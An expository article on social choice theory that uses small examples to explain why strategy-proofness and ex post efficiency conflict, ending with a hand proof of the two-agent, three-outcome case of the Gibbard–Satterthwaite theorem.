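# Strategy-proofness and ex post efficiency when there are few people and few outcomes

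## What is the planner being asked to do?

Strategy-proofness and ex post efficiency are two standards for rules that turn people's reported preferences into one collective decision. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever do better by misreporting their preferences. It is ex post efficient if, given everyone's true preferences, no other possible decision would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Economists study both standards in social choice theory, which deals mainly with voting, and in mechanism design, which also covers auctions, public projects and trade. The standards often conflict, even with only two people and two or three possible decisions. In cases that small, one can list the relevant misreports and see which ones cause the conflict.

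Suppose Ann and Bob are going to dinner together, and a friend, the planner, will book a French, Indian or Thai restaurant. The planner does not know what either of them likes and can only ask. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, point out that if preferences were publicly known, there would be no problem, because the planner would just make the best choice. The difficulty is that Ann and Bob know how the planner will use their answers.

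Suppose the planner gives a restaurant two points for each first place and one for each second place, and breaks ties alphabetically. Ann likes Thai best, then Indian, then French. Bob likes Indian best, then Thai, then French. If both are honest, Indian and Thai tie at three points and the planner books Indian. But if Ann lies and ranks Indian last, which the planner cannot detect, Indian drops to two points and Thai, her favourite, wins with three.

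### Types, rules and lies

Ann and Bob are the agents, and the restaurants are the outcomes. An agent's type is the private information that the planner lacks. Here it is a ranking of the outcomes, and in other problems it is a number for how much something is worth to the agent. An agent's domain is the set of types that the agent may have. Three restaurants allow six strict rankings (rankings without ties), so if the planner can't rule any out, each domain contains six types. A profile is one type for each agent, so there are 36 profiles. A rule assigns an outcome to every reported profile, along with payments where the planner may use them. Even this dinner has 3³⁶ possible rules without payments, about 150 quadrillion.

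To define strategy-proofness, write $f$ for the rule, $t_i$ for agent $i$'s true type, $t_i'$ for some other type the agent might claim, and $t_{-i}$ for whatever the others report. Let $u_i(x; t_i)$ measure how much agent $i$ likes $x$ when the true type is $t_i$. The rule is strategy-proof if

$$u_i(f(t_i, t_{-i}); t_i) \ \ge\ u_i(f(t_i', t_{-i}); t_i)$$

for every agent, every true type, every lie and every report by the others. With rankings the inequality only means "at least as high in the ranking". Each single instance of it, for one true type, one lie and one report by the others, is an incentive constraint. The points rule breaks the constraint for Ann's true ranking, her lie about Indian food, and Bob's honest report. One broken constraint is enough to disqualify a rule.

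This is a demanding standard, because honesty has to be best for Ann whatever Bob reports, including reports she thinks very unlikely. When it is, game theorists call honesty a dominant strategy. Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker, since honesty only has to be best on average, given correct beliefs about the other agents. But a planner who relies on averages has to know what probabilities the agents assign to one another's types, as Dasgupta and colleagues note. Under the stronger standard, the planner doesn't need to know these beliefs.

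The planner could do something other than ask for rankings, such as letting Ann and Bob veto restaurants in turn or running several rounds of bargaining. But by the revelation principle, if every type of every agent has a dominant strategy in a procedure, the planner can get the same outcomes by asking agents for their types. The new rule simply plays those dominant strategies on the agents' behalf. Lying to it has the same effect as playing the original procedure as if one were somebody else, which never helps, since one's own strategy was already dominant. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain for bargaining that anyone with a reason to lie to the new rule would have had a reason to lie to himself in the old game. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, gave the first version of the principle, and several economists later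 extended it to Bayesian incentive compatibility. So if no rule that asks for types and makes honesty a dominant strategy has some desirable property, no other procedure with dominant strategies has it either.

Translating a rule into a direct one does lose something. Dasgupta and colleagues constructed an example with eight outcomes in which the direct rule gains extra, untruthful dominant strategies, and the result is wasteful if both agents use them. The example depends on agents being indifferent between outcomes, so the problem cannot arise with strict rankings. Asking for types outright also has practical drawbacks. badger (2014), in *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle*, an introduction for non-specialists, mentions types too complicated to communicate, worries about privacy, and agents who doubt that the planner will stick to the announced rule.

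badger also makes an observation that explains much of the interest in tiny examples. If a rule is strategy-proof and one deletes some types from the domains, it stays strategy-proof, because the remaining constraints all held before. Efficiency at each profile survives deletion too. A clash between the two on a handful of types is therefore a clash on every larger domain that contains them, provided the outcomes stay the same. The requirement that there be no dictator does not carry over in this way, since a rule can favour one agent throughout a small domain and stop doing so outside it.

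### Two meanings of ex post efficiency

Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when people's welfare is evaluated and whether incentive constraints are taken into account. Ex post efficiency is judged at the latest stage, when all types are known, and separately for each profile of types. The literature uses two different tests for whether a decision is wasteful.

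The weaker test is Pareto efficiency, which an outcome passes if no feasible alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. Applying it requires only the agents' rankings of the outcomes. In the dinner example, French fails because both agents rank it below Indian and Thai, which both pass.

Surplus efficiency is a stronger test than Pareto efficiency. It requires an outcome to have the highest total value to the agents, so we need to know how much each agent values each outcome. Suppose dinner at the Thai restaurant is worth $30 to Ann and $5 to Bob, dinner at the Indian one is worth $20 to Ann and $25 to Bob, and French is worth nothing to either. Thai is Pareto efficient, since any other choice is worse for Ann. But it is not surplus efficient, because its total value is $35 and Indian's is $45. Every surplus-efficient outcome is also Pareto efficient, because any alternative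 that was better for one agent and no worse for the other would have a higher total.

No rule that uses only rankings can pass the surplus test at every profile. If Ann's value for Indian falls from $20 to $5, the totals become $35 for Thai and $30 for Indian, so Thai should now win even though neither agent's ranking has changed.

Once agents can pay each other, the two tests give the same result. Economists usually assume quasi-linear preferences, meaning that an agent ends up with the value of the outcome minus whatever the agent pays. With the original numbers, if the planner books Thai, Bob could offer Ann $15 to switch to Indian. Ann would end up with $35 instead of $30, and Bob with $10 instead of $5. So when payments are possible, staying with Thai is wasteful even by the Pareto test. The same reasoning applies to any outcome with less than the highest total value, as long as the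 agents have enough money, because switching to the outcome with the highest total creates a gain they can share.

Money can also be wasted. If Ann and Bob each hand over $5 that nobody ever uses, giving it back would make both better off. So when there are payments, surplus efficiency requires choosing the outcome with the highest total value and keeping all the money within the group. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, include both requirements in their definition, calling them "decision efficiency" and "budget balance". Budget balance means that payments among the agents add up to zero at every profile.

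Papers differ on whether money paid to the planner counts as waste, which can make their results look more contradictory than they are. Myerson and Satterthwaite apply "ex post efficient" only to the decision about who gets the object. In their setting the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, so they don't need to require budget balance separately. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) defines an outcome as efficient if no change could improve matters for the agents without reducing the total that the planner collects, so money the planner collects is not treated as lost. Whether such a payment is waste depends on whether the planner belongs to the group whose welfare counts. In what follows, only the agents' welfare counts, so payments to the planner are waste.

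### A dictator meets both standards

Strategy-proofness and Pareto efficiency are always compatible when rankings are strict. Suppose the planner ignores Bob and books whichever restaurant Ann ranks first. Ann cannot gain by lying because honesty already gets her favourite, and Bob cannot gain because his report has no effect. The result is Pareto efficient at every profile because any other restaurant would be worse for Ann. This argument works for any number of outcomes and any set of possible strict rankings; as *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains* (2022) notes, dictatorships are strategy-proof on arbitrary domains.

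The assumption of strict preferences matters for ex post efficiency. If Ann likes Indian and Thai equally, a planner who breaks her tie without consulting Bob may pick the one he dislikes, which is inefficient. With two agents, the planner can easily fix this by letting Bob choose among Ann's favourites. Ann still always gets a favourite, and Bob's report cannot change the set he chooses from, so neither can gain by lying.

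When economists write that strategy-proofness and efficiency are incompatible, they are either leaving out a further requirement or using "efficiency" in the surplus sense. Schummer (1999), in *Strategy-proofness versus efficiency for small domains of preferences over public goods*, states explicitly that the incompatibility means only dictatorial rules satisfy both. Every impossibility result in this area adds at least one further requirement, and it helps to know which one the result depends on.

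The simplest requirement is that there be no dictator. This is a serious constraint only when every strategy-proof rule is dictatorial, which is the case, by Gibbard's theorem, when three or more outcomes can win and people may rank the outcomes in any order.

A planner may instead require the choice to respond to how strongly people feel. A dictatorship does not meet this requirement, since with the original numbers Ann's $10 preference for Thai overrides Bob's $20 preference for Indian. Surplus efficiency does, but without payments it gives Ann a reason to lie. If she claims to value Indian at $5 instead of her true $20, the reported totals favour Thai, which she values at $30. The incentive constraint against this lie is violated because it requires $20 to be at least $30. Responding to strength of feeling can cause problems even under the weaker Bayesian standard. *A General Impossibility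 Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023), where types are utility numbers between 0 and 1, covers cases as small as two agents and two alternatives.

Payments can make exaggeration expensive enough to stop it. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a way to do this that is strategy-proof and always selects the outcome with the highest total value. Its main drawback, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize, is that the payments generally don't sum to zero, and returning any surplus to the participants removes their reason to be honest. Requiring the budget to balance can therefore also produce an impossibility. Nath and Sandholm's *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) proves that any strategy-proof, budget-balanced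 rule that does not use chance must ignore some agent's values when it picks the outcome.

The last requirement commonly added is participation, which means that no agent ends up worse off than by staying out. It hardly matters when a group is choosing dinner, but it matters a great deal when one agent owns something at the start. A buyer who could dictate the outcome would take the seller's goods, leaving the seller worse off than if he had stayed out. Authors often impose several of these requirements together, as in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (2026), which concerns rules that are efficient and balanced and satisfy participation.

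### Coarse outcomes and counting constraints

An outcome space is coarse when it is so small that the planner cannot finely adjust the choice to what people report. When friends split a bill, the planner can shift a cent from one to the other. When they choose among three restaurants and Ann's taste for Thai food grows slightly stronger, the planner can only keep the same restaurant or switch to a different one. Payments, where the planner may use them, are valuable partly because the planner can adjust them finely even when the outcomes are coarse.

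Coarseness also helps the planner, though, because few outcomes mean few rankings and so few possible lies. Two agents with $k$ types each face $2k^2(k-1)$ incentive constraints, since each agent has $k$ true types, $k-1$ lies for each type, and $k$ possible reports by the other agent to consider. Two restaurants give two types and 8 constraints, three give six types and 360, and four give 24 types and 26,496. Some conflicts arise without coarseness. Dasgupta and colleagues also found dictatorship in an exchange economy, where people trade goods that they can divide as finely as they like.

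In the three-restaurant problem, the planner must make 36 choices, one per profile, that together satisfy 360 constraints. Having so many constraints is a reason to suspect a conflict, but it doesn't prove one, because the constraints are inequalities and one choice can satisfy many of them at once. The dictatorial rule, for example, satisfies all 360.

In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, an object is worth either 1 or 4 to its seller and either 0 or 3 to a buyer. The planner wants a strategy-proof rule under which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more, the buyer's payment goes to the seller, and neither side ever loses by taking part. The planner must set four payments, one for each pair of values, subject to 8 incentive constraints and 8 participation constraints. A fixed price of 2, with trade only if both are willing, satisfies all of these constraints.

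In an example from Manea and Maskin (2022), the seller's value is either 3 or some number between 0 and 1, and the buyer's is either 1 or 4. There are again four payments and 16 inequalities, but no rule works. When both values are low, the object must change hands, and the buyer will pay at most 1. A high-value buyer facing the low-value seller could pretend to have the low value, so that buyer must not pay more than 1 either. When both values are high, the object must also change hands, and the seller needs at least 3. A low-value seller facing the high-value buyer could pretend to have the high value, so that seller must get at least 3 too. When a low-value seller meets a high-value buyer, the price therefore has to be both at most 1 and at least 3, which is impossible.

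The proof uses only four of the 16 inequalities, which together imply that 1 is at least 3. A short list of constraints that implies a false statement is a certificate of impossibility, and anyone can check it by hand.

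## Can both requirements be met with only two outcomes?

Yes, if nobody is indifferent and only rankings count. Suppose Ann and Bob share a house, and their landlord will paint the kitchen either red or blue. Each has two possible types, wanting red and wanting blue, so there are four profiles and 2⁴ = 16 rules, few enough to check them all.

If Bob's report is fixed, Ann can gain by lying only if the kitchen turns out red when she asks for blue and blue when she asks for red. This is true whether she wants red or blue, and the same reasoning applies to Bob. The eight incentive constraints therefore reduce to four conditions. For each agent and each report by the other, the kitchen must not switch from red to blue when the agent switches from asking for blue to asking for red. A rule that meets all four conditions is monotone. With two outcomes and strict rankings, a rule is strategy-proof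 exactly when it is monotone.

| Rule | Both want red | Only Ann does | Only Bob does | Neither does | A lie that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann decides | red | red | blue | blue | none |
| Bob decides | red | blue | red | blue | none |
| Red only if both want it | red | blue | blue | blue | none |
| Red if either wants it | red | red | red | blue | none |
| Always red | red | red | red | red | none |
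| Always blue | blue | blue | blue | blue | none |
| Red unless only Bob wants it | red | red | blue | red | neither wants red, Bob asks for it |
| Red unless only Ann wants it | red | blue | red | red | neither wants red, Ann asks for it |
| Red if they agree | red | blue | blue | red | neither wants red, either asks for it |
| Red only if neither wants it | blue | blue | blue | red | neither wants red, either asks for it |
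| Red unless both want it | blue | red | red | red | both want red, either asks for blue |
| Red if exactly one wants it | blue | red | red | blue | both want red, either asks for blue |
| The opposite of Ann's wish | blue | blue | red | red | both want red, Ann asks for blue |
| The opposite of Bob's wish | blue | red | blue | red | both want red, Bob asks for blue |
| Red only if Ann alone wants it | blue | red | blue | blue | both want red, Bob asks for blue |
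| Red only if Bob alone wants it | blue | blue | red | blue | both want red, Ann asks for blue |

Six rules are strategy-proof. Pareto efficiency restricts the choice of colour only when Ann and Bob want the same one, because when they disagree, changing the colour always makes one of them worse off. This requirement excludes the two rules that ignore both reports and leaves the first four rows: Ann decides, Bob decides, either can block red, or either can insist on red. The last two have no dictator, so the landlord can meet both requirements and still give both agents a say.

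With any number of agents, the only inefficient strategy-proof rules are the two constant rules. If red wins at some profile and the agents who asked for blue switch to red one at a time, red keeps winning, so it wins when everybody wants it. The same argument works for blue. *The Theory of Social Choice* (Fishburn, 1973) notes this consequence of monotonicity, and *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) states it for strategy-proof rules.

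If a third housemate, Cat, moves in, there are eight profiles and 2⁸ = 256 rules. Of these, 20 are strategy-proof, and 18 of those 20 are also Pareto efficient. Under three of the 18, one person decides alone. Under six, one person has no influence, and red needs both of the other two votes (three rules) or only one of them (three rules). Under one rule red needs all three votes, and under another it needs only one. Under three, red needs a particular person's vote and at least one other. Under another three, red wins if a particular person wants it or if both of the others do. The last rule is majority rule.

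These totals are known as Dedekind numbers. For two to five agents, the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists them as 6, 20, 168 and 7,581 (*Dedekind numbers or Dedekind's problem*). Without the constant rules, the totals are 4, 18, 166 and 7,579 (OEIS, *Dedekind numbers*). Two of the four efficient rules for two agents are dictatorships, compared with five of the 7,579 for five agents.

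The counts depend on strict rankings. If Ann and Bob may also be indifferent, there are nine profiles and 512 rules, of which 20 are strategy-proof and eight are also Pareto efficient. Efficiency requires that when only one of them cares, that person gets the colour he or she wants. The eight rules are the four efficient ones from the table, each combined with either colour for the case where neither cares. Larger groups allow more freedom because an indifferent person has no reason to lie, so the planner can let a report of indifference change how the others settle the matter. *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (2022) describes rules that use an ordered list of committees, in which the first committee that isn't indifferent makes the choice.

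### Majority rule and May's theorem

Suppose the landlord paints the kitchen red if an odd number of the three housemates ask for red, and blue otherwise. This rule is Pareto efficient, since three requests for red produce red and none produce blue. It also treats the three people alike and the two colours alike. But suppose Ann and Bob want red and Cat wants blue. Two is even, so the kitchen will be blue. If Ann asks for blue instead, only Bob is asking for red, and the kitchen will be red. Changing any one person's request always changes the colour, so whenever the three disagree, someone on the losing side gains by lying.

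Majority rule is the only strategy-proof rule for three people that treats the people alike (anonymity) and the outcomes alike (neutrality). Suppose blue won at some profile where exactly two people want red. By anonymity, blue would win whenever exactly two people want red. By neutrality, red would win whenever exactly two people want blue, that is, whenever exactly one wants red. So if a second person switched to red, the kitchen would go from red to blue, which would violate monotonicity. Red must therefore win whenever exactly two people want it, and by monotonicity also when all three do. By neutrality, the same is true of blue.

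The result is a version of May's theorem, from May's *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952). Grossi derives the strategy-proof version for any odd number of voters. Manning (2025) points out in *A tour of social choice theory* that for an even number, no rule without ties is anonymous, neutral and monotone. For example, suppose Ann wants red, Bob wants blue, and the rule picks red for the kitchen. If they trade preferences, anonymity requires the kitchen to stay red. But trading preferences has the same effect as swapping the colours' names, so neutrality requires blue. The landlord can avoid this conflict by tossing a coin when Ann and Bob disagree. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, because asking for one's favourite colour raises its chance from 0 to ½ or from ½ to 1.

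Groups can't gain by lying together under a monotone rule either. If the kitchen is going to be blue, only people who want red would welcome a change, and they are already asking for red. *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020) defines strategy-proofness as ruling out gains from group lies as well as individual ones. This makes no difference when there are only two outcomes and nobody is indifferent.

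### When strength of preference counts

The answer becomes no if the landlord wants to maximise total value and cannot use payments. Suppose he is deciding whether to build a patio. It is worth either 1 or 10 to Ann, and only she knows which. Everyone knows that Bob, whose window is next to it, would lose 5. Surplus efficiency requires building the patio if Ann's value is 10, because the total is 5, but not if her value is 1, because the total is −4. But if her value is 1, she can report 10 and get 1 instead of 0. The incentive constraint against this lie requires 0 to be at least 1, which is false, so no rule can be both strategy-proof and surplus efficient here.

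This example has two profiles and four rules. The two strategy-proof rules are always building, which loses 4 when Ann's value is 1, and never building, which loses 5 when her value is 10. Relaxing the requirement to Bayesian incentive compatibility doesn't help, because Bob has nothing to report and so Ann has no uncertainty about his report to average over. Requiring Ann to pay Bob 5 for the patio would help, because she would then ask for it only when it was worth 10 to her.

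The same problem arises for all values and any number of agents. Suppose the other agents' reports are fixed and Ann wants the patio, either a little or a lot. If only one of these two reports got her the patio, she would make that report in both cases, so a strategy-proof rule must give the same result for both. The same holds if she opposes the patio a little or a lot. If two profiles differ only in how strongly agents prefer their outcomes, we can get from one to the other by changing one agent's value at a time, and the result never changes along the way. With two outcomes and no payments, a strategy-proof rule can therefore depend only on which outcome each agent prefers, not on how strongly they prefer it.

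The landlord might try a lottery, with a better chance of a patio for people who want it more. Let $p(v)$ be the probability of building when Ann reports the value $v$ and the others' reports stay fixed. If her true value is $v$ and she reports $w$, she can expect $v\,p(w)$. Strategy-proofness requires

$$v\,p(v) \ge v\,p(w) \quad\text{and}\quad w\,p(w) \ge w\,p(v).$$

If $v$ and $w$ are both positive, dividing by them gives $p(v) \ge p(w)$ and $p(w) \ge p(v)$, so the two probabilities are equal. If both are negative, dividing reverses both inequalities and the probabilities are again equal. Anyone who wants the patio at all prefers a higher chance of getting it, so everyone who wants it would report whichever value gave the highest chance. (Lotteries over three outcomes can reveal something about strength of preference, because people may have to weigh a chance of their favourite against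 the certainty of their second choice.)

Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate the incentive to exaggerate with an election in which voters grade the candidates from 1 to 10. A voter who thinks two candidates deserve 8 and 7 does better by giving them 10 and 1. They prove that, with a very large electorate and any number of candidates, a strategy-proof rule that almost never leaves the winner to chance must depend only on voters' rankings.

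Under the weaker Bayesian standard, the same calculation applies only to Ann's chance of getting the patio averaged over what the others might report. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, asked whether a planner who must treat all agents alike can benefit from the weaker standard. With two agents the planner can't, because the highest expected total value always comes from requiring either one supporter or two. With three or more agents, the planner sometimes can. In their example, two agents each value a reform at 10 or −100, and a third values it at 1 or −1, with equal chances. Among the rules that only count supporters, the best requires all three to be in favour and gives an expected total of 21/8. Their rule also allows the reform when the reports are 10, 10 and −1, which raises the expected total to 5.

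The third agent has no reason to lie as long as she doesn't know what the others reported, because the chance of reform is ¼ whatever she reports. Keeping it at ¼ even for a report of −100 requires the strange provision that the reform goes ahead if all three report −100. But if she opposed the reform and knew that the others had both reported 10, she could stop it by reporting −100 instead of −1. So the rule is not strategy-proof, and Azrieli and colleagues note that no rule that uses intensities would be.

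### Is Pareto efficiency enough?

One reply is that the patio example requires a comparison that makes no sense. Fishburn distinguishes two kinds of preference intensity. The first compares one person's preferences with each other, such as whether she prefers her first choice to her second more strongly than her second to her third. The second compares the strength of different people's preferences. With only two outcomes, each person has only one gap to consider, so the first kind of comparison is unavailable, and adding Ann's 10 to Bob's −5 relies on the second. If we rescaled Ann's possible values from 1 and 10 to 0.4 and 4, the patio would never be worth building, although nothing about Ann had changed. Without payments or further outcomes, Ann would make the same choices in every lottery the landlord could offer, whether she valued the patio at 1 or 10.

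Dasgupta and Maskin attribute a similar view to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Letting a person choose between two options shows which one she prefers, but he thought there was no reliable way to find out how strongly she prefers it. On this view, the planner should require only Pareto efficiency, which voting can achieve.

The reply is strong, but Pareto efficiency is a weak requirement. Always building the patio and never building it both satisfy it. *Optimal Voting Rules* points out more generally that there can be very many Pareto-efficient results, and that votes alone give little guidance in choosing among efficient rules. Statistical information about preferences can help. If Ann's value is 10 with probability $q$, always building gives an average total of $9q - 4$, so it beats never building when $q$ is above 4/9. In voting problems where all agents' values come from the same distribution,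 Azrieli and colleagues show that the best anonymous rule sets a threshold based on average intensities. If supporters gain 1 on average and opponents lose 3, a proposal should pass only if more than three quarters of the voters want it. But these calculations also add up values across people, so a planner who accepts the reply can't use them.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, give an argument that needs no comparison between people. Two agents face a choice between two options, and each has a stake of 1 or 2 in one option or the other, with all four possibilities equally likely. If they vote and toss a coin when they disagree, each wins half of the disagreements, whatever the stakes. If the planner could choose the option with the higher total and toss a coin only when the stakes were equal, each agent would win three quarters of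 the disagreements in which her own stake was 2 and one quarter of those in which it was 1. Before learning her stake, each agent would prefer this, because she would trade wins that matter less to her for wins that matter more. But the planner can't carry out this rule, because each agent would always claim a stake of 2.

*A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* describes a similar dilemma that Kikuchi and Koriyama found among groups that each divide a voting weight between two alternatives. Each group does best by putting all its weight on one alternative, whatever the others do. But if they all do so, another division of the weights would be better for some groups and worse for none.

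Once Jackson and Sonnenschein's agents know their stakes, the coin toss is Pareto efficient, since any other choice would be worse for one of them. So the reply holds for ex post efficiency, which we judge after types are known, but fails if we judge efficiency beforehand.

Jackson and Sonnenschein also show how to recover most of the loss when many independent decisions of the same kind are made together. The planner limits how often each agent may report each stake, so an agent who claims a stake of 2 on one decision has fewer such claims left for the others. As the number of decisions grows, the share on which agents have to lie shrinks towards zero. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the original paper and confirms the theorem. The method relies on the Bayesian standard and on knowing how likely each stake is. It also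 involves more than two outcomes, because even two yes-or-no decisions have four possible combined results.

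## Why does a third outcome leave only dictators?

When Ann and Bob had two colours to choose from, four rules were both strategy-proof and Pareto efficient, and two of the four had no dictator. With three restaurants, only two rules have both properties. One always books Ann's favourite and the other always books Bob's. This is the smallest case of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

The theorem covers any number of agents and any set of three or more outcomes. Each agent may have any strict ranking, and the rule picks one outcome for each profile of rankings, without using chance. If every outcome wins at some profile, the rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is dictatorial. Grossi gives the theorem in this form. A strategy-proof rule is still dictatorial if some outcomes never win, as long as at least three can, and the dictator then gets their favourite among the outcomes that can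 win.

This statement requires that every outcome can win, instead of requiring efficiency. Any efficient rule meets this condition, since it must book Thai when both agents like Thai best. With strict rankings, a strategy-proof rule that meets the condition is also efficient, as Endriss (2024) points out in *Automated Reasoning 2*, a lecture on computer proofs.

### From conjecture to theorem

In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson wrote that there was probably no voting procedure under which voters never gain by voting strategically. According to Vlek's *Allan Gibbard* (2009), they proved something similar only for a class of procedures called majority games. In 1960 the economist William Vickrey had approached the question from Arrow's theorem of 1951, which concerns methods for combining individual rankings into a group ranking. Arrow required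 the group to follow its members when they all agree, and to rank any two options only by how the members rank those two. With three or more options, the only methods that meet both requirements copy one person's ranking. Vickrey saw that conditions like Arrow's make a voting rule strategy-proof, and he conjectured that every strategy-proof rule meets them.

The philosopher Gibbard proved the general result in 1973, confirming Vickrey's guess. The economist Mark Satterthwaite found it independently. He finished his doctorate in 1973 (Eichinger 2009, *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*) and circulated *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions* as a working paper in 1974. The *Journal of Economic Theory* published it in 1975.

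### Counting the rules

TIF stands for the ranking that puts Thai first, Indian second and French last, and the other five rankings have similar abbreviations. As before, there are 36 profiles, 360 incentive constraints and 3³⁶ possible rules, which is 150,094,635,296,999,121 rules (Endriss 2023, *Automated Reasoning 1*). A computer that tested a billion rules a second would need almost five years to test them all.

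Efficiency shrinks the problem a great deal:

| Profiles | Number | Efficient restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob have the same favourite | 12 | that favourite |
| Different favourites, and both rank the remaining restaurant second | 6 | all three |
| Different favourites, and at least one of them ranks the remaining restaurant last | 18 | the two favourites |

The two agents share a favourite in 12 profiles, because there are three possible favourites and each agent can order the other two restaurants in two ways. When the favourites differ, say Thai for Ann and Indian for Bob, each favourite is efficient because any change would hurt the person who likes it best. French is efficient only if both rank it second. If Ann ranked it last, for example, both would prefer Indian. There are six ways to pick two different favourites, and each gives one profile where both agents rank the remaining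 restaurant second. In the other 18 of the 24 profiles with different favourites, only the two favourites are efficient.

The planner therefore has one option at 12 profiles, two at 18 and three at 6, which makes 2¹⁸ × 3⁶ = 191,102,976 efficient rules. Under all but two of them, someone can gain at some profile by lying about their preferences.

### What can Ann get?

A computer can easily check 191 million rules, but a proof by hand also explains why they fail. The proof needs only one consequence of efficiency, that when both agents have the same favourite, the planner books it.

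For a fixed report by Bob, Ann's option set contains every restaurant she can get by reporting one of the six rankings. Ann has no reason to lie exactly when the planner always gives her the restaurant she ranks highest in this set, since otherwise she could get it by reporting a different ranking. Bob's favourite is always in the set, because if Ann also ranks it first, ex post efficiency requires the planner to choose it.

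So if Bob's favourite is Thai, Ann's option set is Thai alone, Thai and Indian, Thai and French, or all three. Bob has six possible rankings, and each allows four option sets, so 4⁶ = 4,096 rules always book a shared favourite and never reward Ann for lying. Only two of these also never reward Bob for lying.

Suppose Ann can get Indian when Bob reports TIF but not when he reports TFI. If her ranking is ITF, the outcome is Indian when Bob reports TIF and Thai when he reports TFI. So if Bob's true ranking is TIF, he can get his favourite by reporting TFI instead. A similar lie works whenever two rankings with the same favourite give Ann different option sets. Under a strategy-proof rule, her option set can therefore depend only on Bob's favourite, which leaves 4³ = 64 rules.

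Suppose that when Bob's favourite is Thai, Ann can get Thai or Indian but not French. If her true ranking is FIT and his is TFI, she gets Indian, which he likes least. If he instead claims that French is his favourite, both reports rank it first and the planner books French, which he prefers to Indian. A strategy-proof rule therefore can't give Ann this option set. The same argument with Indian and French swapped rules out the option set of Thai and French. So for each favourite of Bob's, Ann can get either that restaurant alone or all three, which leaves 2³ = 8 rules.

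Six of these eight are mixtures, in which Bob can secure at least one restaurant by naming it as his favourite, but not all three. Suppose Ann can get only Thai when Bob names Thai, but anything when he names Indian. Let Bob rank Indian first, Thai second and French last, and let Ann like French best. If Bob names Indian truthfully, he gets French. If he names Thai instead, he gets Thai, which he prefers. Every mixture fails in the same way. When Bob cannot secure his favourite but can secure his second choice, and Ann would otherwise pick his last choice, he does better by naming his second choice.

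In the two remaining rules, either Ann can always get any outcome, which makes her the dictator, or she can only ever get Bob's favourite, which makes him the dictator. *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences* (Barberà and Peleg, 1990) uses option sets to prove a version of the theorem in which each agent must value similar outcomes similarly.

### Seventeen strategy-proof rules

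If the planner gives up efficiency, 15 more strategy-proof rules become available. Three of them always book the same restaurant.

Another twelve rules choose between exactly two restaurants. Suppose only Thai and Indian can ever win. If Ann ranks Thai above Indian, where she puts French cannot affect the result, since otherwise she would always report whichever ranking got her Thai. The planner is therefore choosing between two outcomes, as in the kitchen problem, which had four strategy-proof rules under which either colour could win. There are three pairs of restaurants, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 such rules.

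If all three restaurants can win, only the two dictatorships are strategy-proof. To prove this, we only have to show that the planner books any shared favourite, because the rest of the argument relied on nothing else. Suppose Thai wins at some profile. If Ann switches to any report that puts Thai first, Thai must still win. Otherwise, if Thai were really her favourite, she could get it by giving her old report. The same reasoning applies when Bob then switches to a report that puts Thai first, so Thai wins whenever both put it first. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) contains the same step for any number of agents.

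The total is 3 + 12 + 2 = 17. The first fifteen are inefficient, because each has a restaurant it never books, even when both agents like that restaurant best.

Endriss proved that the only strategy-proof rules using all three restaurants are the dictatorships, without checking rules one by one. The proof uses 108 yes-or-no statements of the form "this restaurant wins at this profile" and 1,445 short conditions on them. Of these conditions, 1,296 express strategy-proofness, and the rest require that exactly one restaurant wins at each profile, that each restaurant wins somewhere, and that neither agent is a dictator. A computer search found that no assignment of yes and no to the statements meets all the conditions. In a follow-up lecture, *Automated Reasoning 3* (2024), Endriss extracted a set of 199 conditions that already contradict each other, but no longer do if any one of them is dropped.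 Of these, 158 concern strategy-proofness. This set is enough to prove the impossibility, but it is poorly suited to human readers, and there may be smaller ones.

### What does the third restaurant change?

Option sets also show why two outcomes allow rules other than dictatorship. With two colours, for each of Bob's two reports, a rule can limit Ann to the colour he asks for or let her choose between both. That gives four rules, and all of them are strategy-proof, including the two in which Ann's options depend on Bob's report. Under the rule "red if either wants it", for example, Ann can get only red when Bob asks for red, and either colour when he asks for blue. If Bob wants blue and Ann picks red, he gains nothing by asking for red, because he already has it. With only two colours, he has no middle choice that he could get by lying.

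Suppose the planner applies a rule of this kind to three restaurants. Thai is the default, and the planner leaves it only for a restaurant that both agents prefer. If they both prefer Indian and French to Thai, Ann picks between those two. The rule is efficient, neither agent is a dictator, and each can insist on Thai. But suppose Ann's ranking is IFT and Bob's is FIT. If both report truthfully, Ann picks Indian. If Bob claims to prefer Thai to Indian, French is the only restaurant that both appear to prefer to Thai, so the planner books French, Bob's favourite. In a vote between only Thai and Indian, a false vote for Thai could only have got him Thai, but with a third restaurant it also affects the choice between Indian and French.

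Gibbard's own proof, as Vlek sets it out, applies this idea to all the pairs at once. In the dinner example, the planner can hold a vote between Thai and Indian by moving French to last place in both rankings and applying the rule. Such a vote can work in four ways for each of the three pairs: Ann decides, Bob decides, the first restaurant wins whenever they disagree, or the second does. That makes 4³ = 64 combinations.

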